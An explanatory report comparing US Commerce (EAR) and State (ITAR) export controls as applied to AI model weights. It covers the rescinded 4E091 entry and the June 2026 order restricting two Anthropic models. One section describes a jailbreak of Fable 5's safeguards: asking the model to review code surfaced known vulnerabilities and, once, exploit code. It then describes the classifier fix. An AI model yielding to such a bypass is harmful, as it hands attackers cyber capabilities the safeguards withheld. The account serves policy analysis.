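# Moving AI model weights from Commerce export controls to the US Munitions List

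## The two US export control regimes and how they apply to software

Export controls are laws that require government permission to send certain goods, software and know-how out of a country. The United States has two main sets. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover ordinary civilian goods and "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other items on the US Munitions List (USML).

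The Commerce Department has so far handled export controls on AI models. In January 2025 it added the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, to its control list under the code 4E091. It removed the entry on November 19, 2026. The government might instead put such models on the US Munitions List. No agency is known to have proposed this, but it is plausible enough to examine, and the effects would depend mostly on how the two systems differ.

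Goods have crossed between them in both directions, and it is easy to mix the directions up. Commercial satellites went from Commerce to the munitions list in 1999, and some of them came back in 2014. Encryption software started out on the munitions list and left it for Commerce in 1996. So satellites are the precedent for moving AI models onto the list, and encryption is the precedent for taking something off it. Both episodes have left marks on the current Commerce rules: BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* has one special definition of "export" for encryption software and another for handing a spacecraft to a foreign owner. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that administers the EAR.)

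### Holding the weights and using the model

The most important working files are the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. There are often many billions of them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes them as essentially the "knowledge" of the model. Someone who has the weights, architecture and code has a working copy of the model. They can run it on their own hardware, retrain it for a new purpose, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer has no practical way of getting it back.

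Most people who use a closed model have only hosted access. They send a request over the internet, and the provider's servers run the model and return an answer. The weights stay on those servers, and the provider can refuse a request, keep a log, or close the account at any time.

Commerce recently faced the same difference with AI chips. For years US rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but let them use those chips remotely, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. The rule still controls the hardware rather than treating the rental of a chip as an export. According to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter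 now needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Controlling hosted access to a model poses a similar drafting problem, because controls on the weights do not obviously cover users who never receive them.

### The two systems side by side

| | EAR | ITAR |
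| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) | Arms Export Control Act (AECA), section 38 |
| Agency | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce | Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), State |
| List | Commerce Control List; each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) | US Munitions List, in 21 categories |
| Purpose | To control trade in civilian and dual-use items for national security and foreign policy reasons | To control weapons and items that give a critical military or intelligence advantage |
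| Licensing default | No license, unless the item, destination, user or use triggers one | Approval before any export, unless an exemption applies |
| Maximum criminal penalty | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation |
| Maximum civil penalty | $300,000 before inflation adjustment, or twice the value of the transaction if greater | More than $1.2 million, or twice the value of the transaction if greater |

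The most important difference is the licensing default. Commerce's jurisdiction covers, with some exclusions, everything located in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world. But being "subject to the EAR" only means that Commerce could impose a license requirement, and BIS warns readers not to confuse this with needing a license. A pencil made in Ohio is subject to the EAR, for example, but can be mailed to France without a license. Items with no entry on the Commerce Control List are designated EAR99, and most can be exported without a license unless the buyer, the use or the destination raises a concern. For items that do have an entry, the exporter checks the reasons for control against the country of destination, so the same machine tool might need a license for China but not for Japan.

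At State, by contrast, an exporter must get DDTC's approval before sending a defense article anywhere, unless a specific exemption applies, according to *General Policies and Processes* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A defense article is anything on the munitions list, including related technical data. Treaties with Australia and the United Kingdom add more exemptions, but the exporter has to find one and meet its terms. State also has wide discretion to refuse an application, or to revoke a license without prior notice. It may do so on grounds of world peace, national security or foreign policy, or because it considers this "otherwise advisable".

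The ITAR's fearsome reputation among exporters probably comes partly from its eligibility rules, since the maximum criminal penalties are the same under both regimes. Anyone charged with or convicted of violating certain statutes, including ECRA, is generally ineligible to take part in ITAR business. A company charged with violating Commerce's export controls under ECRA can therefore lose its access to State licensing as well.

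Neither agency has to consult the public before changing its rules. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), for instance, relied on a provision of ECRA to take effect without prior notice or comment. State relies on an exception in administrative law for military and foreign affairs. Both often take comments anyway, sometimes after issuing a rule.

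### The munitions list comes first

An exporter who wants to know which system applies does not get to choose, and does not start with Commerce. The order of review runs as follows:

1. Look for an entry on the munitions list that names or describes the item.
2. If there is none, check the list's catch-all entries, which cover unnamed parts, software and so on that are "specially designed" for something on the list.
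3. If the item is in neither, and no other agency has exclusive control of it, turn to the Commerce Control List.
4. If it has no entry there either, it is EAR99.

If step one finds that an item is on the munitions list, the analysis ends there, because Commerce's own rules exclude whatever State controls exclusively through that list. State confirmed this in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a rule that revised the list. One commenter had objected to new entries for underwater vessels, assuming that Commerce would continue to regulate their commercial use. State replied that, with narrow exceptions, items on the munitions list are not subject to the EAR. The same rule also took lead-free birdshot off the list, which moved it to Commerce's jurisdiction as EAR99.

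A munitions listing would replace Commerce's controls on AI weights rather than add to them. The State Department would designate the weights with the Defense Department's concurrence, and Commerce's license exceptions, country groups and thresholds would no longer apply to them.

If it is unclear which regime covers an item, a company can ask DDTC for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination. DDTC consults Defense and Commerce and gives a preliminary response within 10 working days. If the applicant has no final answer after 45 days, it can ask for faster handling.

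### Where software fits

Both systems developed around physical objects and handle software by analogy. Commerce separates "software" from "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use something. Within software, it separates source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which machines run. The letter in an ECCN shows the category, D for software and E for technology, so 4E091 classified weights as technology.

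The State Department's list has no separate heading for software. Some entries name particular software, and other software can be controlled as "technical data". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and Definitions* applies that term to information needed to design, make, operate or repair a defense article, and to software "directly related" to one. Nearly every category in eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* that lists hardware, from firearms to missiles, has a paragraph near its end that covers the technical data for that hardware. Weights that a contractor trained to steer a particular missile could be controlled this way. A general-purpose chatbot is not directly related to any missile, so it would probably need its own entry.

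Weights fit none of these categories very well. No one writes or reads them, so they are not source code, and they need a separate program to run them, so they are not quite object code. SIPRI concludes that international control lists could conceivably cover trained models as technology, but the standards are open to interpretation and many governments are unsure how to apply them.

Neither regime controls material that is already public, but they define "public" differently. Commerce excludes "published" information and software from the EAR, so a developer that posts its weights for anyone to download generally takes them outside those rules. The equivalent category in State's ITAR is the "public domain", defined by a list of routes that includes newsstands, bookstores, libraries, second-class mail and open conferences in the United States. The list also includes public release approved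 by the relevant government department, but not posting a file on the internet. A developer that uploaded its weights without that approval would therefore have a weaker case for exclusion from the ITAR than from the EAR.

### What counts as an export

Both systems treat sending or carrying an item out of the United States by any means, including electronically, as an export. A *reexport* is a shipment of the item from one foreign country to another. The item remains under US jurisdiction abroad, so a company in Germany may need US government permission to send it on to Brazil.

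Sharing controlled information can count as an export even if nobody leaves the country. A *release* happens when a foreign person learns controlled information by inspecting something that reveals it or through a conversation or written exchange. A release inside the United States is a *deemed export*, which the law treats as an export to the foreign person's own country. A release abroad is a *deemed reexport*. BIS's *Deemed exports* gives the example of a firm in country A that receives US technology and wants to share it with a worker from country B. The firm must first get any license it would need to send the technology to country B.

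An individual is a *foreign person* unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green card holder) or a protected person such as a refugee. Someone on a temporary work visa is therefore a foreign person, however long they have lived in the country. Foreign governments and companies not organized in the United States are also foreign persons.

Commerce's deemed export rule covers technology and source code "but not object code". State's rule covers technical data, which includes software, and has no exception for object code. This difference could determine whether AI companies' foreign staff need licenses. Under Commerce's rule, giving a foreign employee model weights would be a deemed export if Commerce treated the weights as technology, but not if it treated them as object code.

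The agencies also differ on which country the person belongs to. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a university's guide for its researchers, puts the two tests next to each other. Commerce looks at the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. State looks at every country where the person holds citizenship or permanent residency now, and every country where the person has ever held citizenship. Giving up an old passport changes nothing for State. (Giving up an old foreign residency does, since only current residency counts.)

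State's definition of export also covers "defense services", which means helping a foreign person design, build, repair or use a defense article, even if no controlled file changes hands. This could matter a good deal for hosted access, because the provider's business is helping people use the model.

Neither Commerce nor State treats sending or storing unclassified data abroad as an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and no one deliberately stores it in an arms-embargoed country. This would let a developer keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Ireland, for example. It would not help much with serving customers from there, because a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and under the ITAR using a key to decrypt technical data abroad is itself a release. State also has stricter rules for passwords and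 keys. Commerce requires authorization for handing one over if the giver knows that an unauthorized release would result, while State requires it if the password or key can give a foreign person access.

### US parts in foreign products

Suppose a German company builds a software product worth $1 million, of which $200,000 is controlled US software. Can the US government restrict where the product goes?

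Commerce's *de minimis* rule exempts foreign products from the EAR if they contain only a small share of controlled US content. The ceiling is usually 25%, but it drops to 10% for sales to a small group of embargoed or terrorism-listed countries. A German product with 20% controlled US content could therefore be sold to Brazil without being subject to the EAR, but a sale to an embargoed country would still be covered. A separate copy of the US software remains subject to the EAR whatever its value.

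Now suppose that the $200,000 component is on the munitions list. Under the eCFR text, defense articles stay under State's control after someone builds them into another item, unless the ITAR specifically provide otherwise. Exporters call this the "see-through" rule, because State looks through the finished product to the part inside. The German company would need State's approval to ship the product to Brazil whether the component made up 20% or 2% of its value. State applied the same principle to improvised explosive devices in its 2025 revision. Such a device is not on the munitions list merely because it is an improvised explosive device, but any defense article inside it is still a defense article.

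The contrast is a little less sharp than the standard account suggests, because Commerce can choose not to apply its de minimis rule. There is no threshold for certain advanced chipmaking equipment, or for foreign encryption technology that incorporates controlled US encryption technology, and Morrison Foerster describe the November 2026 chip rule as effectively a see-through provision. Commerce's "foreign direct product" rules also reach some goods that contain no US parts, because US technology or software was used to make them. But Commerce has to write each of these exceptions individually, while State applies its see-through rule by default.

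Under the EAR, a foreign company that builds a US model into its own product could try to work out what share of the product's value the weights represent to see whether US controls apply, though the calculation would be odd. Under the ITAR, the product would be controlled regardless of that share.

### An engineer in California

An engineer in the US on a temporary work visa is a citizen of India and has never held another citizenship. At her desk in California, she opens a controlled file that belongs to her employer.

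If the EAR govern the file, the employer may not need a license. If the file is object code, opening it is not a deemed export. If it is technology or source code, her opening it counts as an export to India, so the employer looks up the file's ECCN and checks whether that entry requires a license for India. If it does, a license exception may still apply. If no exception applies, the employer must have a license before she opens the file.

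Under the ITAR, most of those ways to avoid a license are unavailable. If the file is technical data, opening it is an export to India, and the employer needs State's advance approval or an applicable exemption. The ITAR has no table of countries under which an export to India might not need a license. The requirement applies even though she only looked at the file on a company computer in California. The text of the ITAR reproduced by CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade rules, requires a license for oral, visual or documentary disclosure regardless of how the information is transmitted.

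Her colleague was born a Chinese citizen and later became a Canadian citizen. Commerce treats him as Canadian, and Canada is about the easiest country to export to. State treats a release to him as an export to both Canada and China. China is on State's list of proscribed countries, for which the ordinary exemptions are generally unavailable, so his employer would need a license that State is very unlikely to grant.

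If either engineer becomes a US permanent resident, the restrictions on sharing with foreign nationals no longer apply to that engineer. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that Commerce's deemed export rules do not apply to permanent residents, and under the ITAR a permanent resident is a US person.

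## How the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights

The controlled file in that example could have been a set of model weights. From January 2025 to November 2026, the Commerce Control List had an entry for them, 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added the entry. The rule took effect a week before President Biden left office.

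BIS never enforced the rule, but anyone drafting a munitions entry for AI models would have to answer the same questions about which models to cover and who may hold a copy.

Most of the rule was about chips. BIS required a license to export the most advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and small orders, and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. The control on weights was a much shorter part of the document, but the chip controls would have had an obvious gap without it, because a company barred from buying the chips to train a model could still have obtained a copy of the finished model.

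### Why BIS wanted to control weights

BIS started from the dangers of the models themselves, citing a February 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI could enable advanced military applications, support cyberattacks, assist mass surveillance and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. For example, a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences might give an amateur working protocols and help troubleshoot them.

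The rule controlled model weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Developers often publish the architecture and supporting code, and a competitor can reverse engineer much of the rest, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. An adversary with everything except the weights could not use the model, and without the chips could not train new weights. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a developer's safeguards.

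BIS also argued that a leak would be permanent, because a terrorist organization that obtained an advanced model's weights even once could keep the model's full capabilities indefinitely and pass copies to anyone.

However, BIS did not want to stop American companies from selling AI abroad. It thought US leadership might require them to store models in foreign data centers to serve customers there properly. The rule also added no restrictions on hosted access, so a customer in Brazil could go on using a model through an app or a programming interface. This fits the worry about permanent leaks better than the worry about amateurs asking chemistry questions, because the provider of a hosted model keeps control of it, but an amateur can still ask it those questions.

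### What the entry covered

The heading of 4E091 reads "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" The definitions are in the notes below it.

*Parameters* meant any value that the model learned during training. This included the weights in the narrow sense and the smaller set of numbers called biases, but not the architecture, training code or training data.

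*Operations* meant the mathematical operations the developer used for pre-training (the long initial phase) and any later training, such as fine-tuning. Operations used to collect and clean the data did not count.

BIS used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for a model's capability, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). For a given architecture, more computation generally gives better performance, and developers set a computing budget before they begin, so they know roughly how much they will use. BIS chose 10^26 because companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling those would have achieved nothing. Government experts expected models above the threshold to be considerably more dangerous. BIS acknowledged that better measures of capability might appear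 and said it would consider them.

The entry excluded published weights. A developer with a closed model above the threshold therefore needed a license to give a copy to one company in India, but could post the weights online for everyone in India to download without one. BIS also included a clause in its security standards for data centers saying that nothing in them prevented "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

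BIS had reasons for this. It knew of no open model that had passed 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. Small research groups use them to study safety and to build defenses against cyberattacks, and small companies had built many of the leading translation applications on them. These are decent arguments for leaving the open models of January 2025 alone, but they are not arguments for letting a developer publish a much more powerful model later without asking anyone. BIS promised only to keep monitoring the risks. As Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out, developers lose control of weights once they publish them. (The State Department's equivalent exclusion for public material is narrower,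 so a munitions entry might not have the same gap.)

### Fine-tuned open models

Many companies train an open model further on their own data and keep the new weights private. Because those weights are unpublished, some of these companies could have needed licenses without an exclusion. BIS therefore excluded models derived from published ones, unless the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a reference amount.

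Suppose a startup begins with an open model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. If it adds another 1 × 10^25, it is well within the allowance. If it adds 6 × 10^25, the resulting model is controlled, because the total reaches 10^26 and the extra training is far above the allowance.

This part of the rule is poorly drafted. BIS gave the fixed allowance as 2.5 × 10^25 in the entry but 2 × 10^25 in its explanation. The 25% test is measured against "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", but 4E091 has two notes with that number. One defines operations in general, and the other sets a threshold that changes with the best open model. Which note applies could matter a great deal to a company with a large fine-tuning budget.

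### Counting to 10^26

BIS included a method for counting operations. For each piece of training data, the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass). This takes about two operations for every parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works backward through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. So the total is roughly

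operations = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. For a language model, D is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Take a model with one trillion parameters (10^12) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^13):

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26

This is just over the line. With fewer than about 16.7 trillion tokens, the same model would have fallen below it.

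BIS derived the formula for a toy model with a single layer, and it leaves out several things that matter in real ones:

- Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, a design called mixture of experts. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion at a time, the estimate would fall to 6 × 10^24, which is nowhere near the threshold.
- Language models also compare the tokens in a passage with one another. The cost of this grows with the length of the passage, and the formula ignores it.
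- D has to count every token the model processes. Going through the same data twice doubles the total.
- Later training has to go on top. This includes reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and then learns from the ones that score well. It is not obvious from the notes how much of the work of producing those answers a developer should count.

The largest omission is synthetic data, meaning training data generated by another model, which BIS covered in a separate provision. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it.

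This could subject a very small model to the controls. For example, a developer might use the answers of a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations as a fifth of the training data for a small model that takes only 10^24. The small model's official total would then be more than 2 × 10^26, so its weights would need the same license as the large model's. BIS presumably wanted to stop developers from copying a frontier model's abilities into a smaller one and exporting that. But the small model might be much less capable than the large one, and the rule made no allowance for this. A company that bought its synthetic data from someone else's closed model would also probably not have known how many operations to add.

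### A threshold that moved with the best open model

4E091 did not cover a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations if open models had caught up with it. A closed model met this test if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than someone using the most efficient published methods would need to match the most advanced published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.

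If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, the effective threshold for closed models would be 3 × 10^26 rather than 10^26. To give companies some certainty, BIS specified that better algorithms should not bring the threshold back down.

BIS reasoned that nobody has much incentive to steal a model when a better one is available for free. The control was therefore meant to apply only to a narrow range of frontier models, and only for a while. BIS saw delaying the worldwide spread of weights as one of the benefits, since it would give the government and developers time to understand each generation of models first. The exclusion applied regardless of the publisher's nationality, so a Chinese company that published a sufficiently good model would have released American developers from the license requirement for every less capable model.

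BIS explained that the exclusion covered closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the entry itself compared the number of training operations, which can give a different result. In the example above, a developer with efficient secret methods might use 2.5 × 10^26 operations to build a model better than any open one, and the model would not be controlled. A less efficient developer might use 3.5 × 10^26 operations to build a worse model and still need a license.

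An exporter could decide for itself that its model fell within the exclusion, relying on BIS guidance or any technical opinions the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy had published. Otherwise it could ask BIS to classify the model.

### Who could receive the weights

By default, a company needed a license to export or reexport controlled weights to any country, including Canada and the United Kingdom, or to transfer them to someone else within a foreign country. The official ground was "regional stability", one of the standard reasons for control under the EAR.

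BIS then made an exception for companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 other places: Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and 11 other European countries, including France, Germany and Ireland. Poland, Portugal and Israel were not on the list. The exception depended on the nationality of the ultimate parent company and on where the weights would go.

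| Recipient | Location of the weights | Result under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US developer | Its own data center in Ireland | No license, if the facility met the security standards |
| French company | Its own data center in Brazil | No license, if the facility met the security standards |
| Indian company | India | License required, presumption of denial |
| Indian company's subsidiary | France | License required, presumption of denial |
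| US developer | Its own data center in China | License required, no exception available |

Under a presumption of denial, BIS expects to refuse an application, and the applicant has to persuade it otherwise. BIS was inconsistent about when this applied. In its explanation of the rule, it wrote that the presumption covered every application involving these weights, but a page later it limited the presumption to countries off the list and promised a presumption of approval for those on it. The regulation itself, reproduced in AGORA's AI policy archive as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), applied the presumption of denial to recipients that were headquartered, or whose parent was headquartered, in a country off the list. The table follows the regulation because it is the text that binds exporters.

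### Security for stored weights

A company that used the exception had to keep the weights in a facility that met specific security standards. For example, the server area could have no windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The data center also had to meet the federal government's standards for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year.

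Other requirements were specific to AI. The company had to store the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, it had to determine how much data the interface legitimately needed to send out, monitor the flow and enforce a limit. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer only a narrow, well-defined set of functions, such as answering queries or fine-tuning.

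This test is stricter than it may sound. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is a file of about two terabytes. Anyone who could extract 127 kilobytes per second would have the whole file in six months (about 15.8 million seconds). That rate is roughly one megabit per second, which is slow even for a home internet connection. A busy commercial service would probably send out more than this in ordinary answers, so it would have to restrict its users to a narrow interface, as most providers of closed models already do.

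The company also had to vet the people with access. Anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another country under a US arms embargo "should be excluded from consideration" for unescorted access. People who had worked for private companies from those countries needed extra vetting. These standards were based on a person's employers rather than their citizenship.

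### Models trained abroad and cloud providers

BIS used a new foreign direct product rule to extend 4E091 to models trained abroad, even if the developer exported nothing from the United States. A French developer training a model in France with French staff, for example, would almost certainly use chips that are under US export controls. The rule treated the data center as a "plant" and the chips as a major component of it, so weights produced there were subject to the EAR anywhere in the world.

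The French developer could still have used its own model in France and, under the exception, copied the weights to its own secure data center in Brazil. But it would have needed US permission to give them to a Brazilian company, and BIS would have presumed against granting it. Fine-tuning or compressing the model, even on chips free of US controls, would not have taken it outside the rule.

The provision also formally applied to a Chinese developer that trained its model on US chips. It is hard to see how BIS would have enforced this, except by restricting the company's access to more chips.

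Foreign companies can also train models inside the United States by renting chips from a cloud provider. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the Washington law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule dealt with the finished weights instead, adding a 28th item to Commerce's list of "red flags", warning signs that should prompt an exporter to ask questions before going ahead.

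Red flag 28 covered a cloud provider that helps train a 4E091 model for a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in a country not on the allied list. For example, the US subsidiary of an Indian company might rent a cluster in Texas. When training ends, the provider hands the weights to the subsidiary, and they are still in the United States. But the subsidiary might well send them to its parent. BIS warned that if the subsidiary did so without a license, the provider might have aided and abetted a violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, and then either apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one.

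### Foreign employees in the United States

Because BIS classified the weights as technology, showing them to a foreign employee in California could count as a deemed export. BIS largely waived the worldwide license requirement for deemed exports by exempting those to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or elsewhere on the allied list.

The waiver had no nationality test, so the engineer from India and a colleague with only Chinese citizenship could both have worked on controlled weights at an American company without a license.

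The waiver did not cover the staff of an Indian company's American subsidiary, and it might not have covered short-term contractors or visiting researchers, depending on how BIS interpreted "permanent" and "regular". It also waived only the regional stability requirement. BIS had separately controlled 4E091 on anti-terrorism grounds for Iran, Syria and North Korea, so an American company would probably still have needed a license for an Iranian engineer on a temporary visa.

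This provision was generous for a rule that otherwise treated a single leak as a potential catastrophe. BIS gave little explanation for it. The most likely reason is that leading AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and requiring a license for each one would have slowed the American developers that BIS wanted to keep ahead. The ITAR have no comparable waiver for all regular employees of American companies.

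### From non-enforcement to repeal

BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 15, 2026 to meet the main security standards for stored weights. It invited comments in the meantime, and the docket lists 67 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, supported the rule, while the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposed it. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies over the rule's impact. Much of that protest was probably about chips, since far more companies and governments want to buy chips than to hold a copy of someone else's closed model.

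In May 2025, shortly before the first compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The announcement did not repeal the rule, so the text of 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster notes that the announcement left companies unsure about parts of the rule that had only codified BIS's earlier guidance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and removed 4E091 from the control list through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS had issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which some commentary mistakenly gives as the date of the rescission. The mistake may come from the Federal Register, whose online record of the January 2025 document now links to a rulemaking titled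 "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion".

BIS kept a few pieces of the old rule. According to Morrison Foerster, these include an exception that lets chip companies ship controlled chips for manufacturing and storage, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule for weights had no purpose without 4E091.

### What the November 2026 rule controls

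The replacement covers chips and remote use of them. It requires a license for chips bound for data centers that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, but only above 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip capability. The main control threshold for advanced AI chips is 4,800 units per chip, so the limit equals 2,500 chips at that threshold, or fewer, more powerful ones. Linked data centers count as one.

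BIS reviews these applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license to continue.

BIS also imposed a license requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Other changes make it harder for chip designers in certain countries to have advanced chips made without a license.

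All this is meant to stop Chinese companies from training and running powerful models. It does not stop an American developer from sending its weights abroad. Closed weights are still subject to the EAR, including the usual restrictions on embargoed countries and on dangerous buyers and uses. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. But without a letter, and unless another entry on the control list covers the model, a developer could now probably send the weights of its best model to an ordinary company in India without a license.

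## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models and the meaning of "export"

The June 2026 letter was the first use of US export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is also the closest the US has come so far to a trial of munitions controls on AI models. Commerce usually requires licenses only for some countries, but this letter required one for every foreign person, which is roughly how the ITAR treat anything on the munitions list.

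### Eighteen days

On June 9, Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 was the same underlying model, limiting public access to these abilities depended largely on its safeguards.

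Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of the safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the government heard about it. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. From then on, Anthropic needed a license to send either model abroad or to release it to any foreign person in the United States, including the company's own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

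Lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed" letter, because BIS privately informs one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the use of a letter is not new, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

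Anthropic turned off both models for everyone that night because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating them when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and Lutnick had decided that the safeguards were appropriate.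 The letter did not mention Fable 5, the version that ordinary customers had been using.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers, describes the terms. Anthropic committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. It set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

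### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, made most of the government's public case. As Rozenshtein (2026) summarizes it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the case was that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Lutnick emphasized a different concern in his letter, warning of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

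Anthropic replied that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. This turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tested other models, three of them (its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

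Anthropic's account is more convincing than the government's, mainly because it is specific. Anthropic names the models, so anyone with a copy of Amazon's report could repeat the test, whereas the government has not published its evidence. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. It is also easier to reproduce a finding than to make it, and the company does not describe how much guidance it gave the other models.

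Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in Commerce. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a recall.

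Officials may have been more worried about future jailbreaks than about this one. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behavior. That would be a coherent reason to restrict Fable 5, but it applies to every other model of similar ability, and Commerce restricted only Anthropic's models.

The fix was fairly modest. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

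### Sorting users by nationality

The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access to both models too. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a student in Ohio on a temporary visa is a foreign person. Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship or immigration status of each of its US users, which people don't normally give when they sign up for a chatbot.

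A munitions listing that covered hosted access would create the same problem, because the ITAR define "foreign person" in much the same way. If a rule limited access to US persons at short notice, the provider of a mass-market product could probably comply only by shutting it down.

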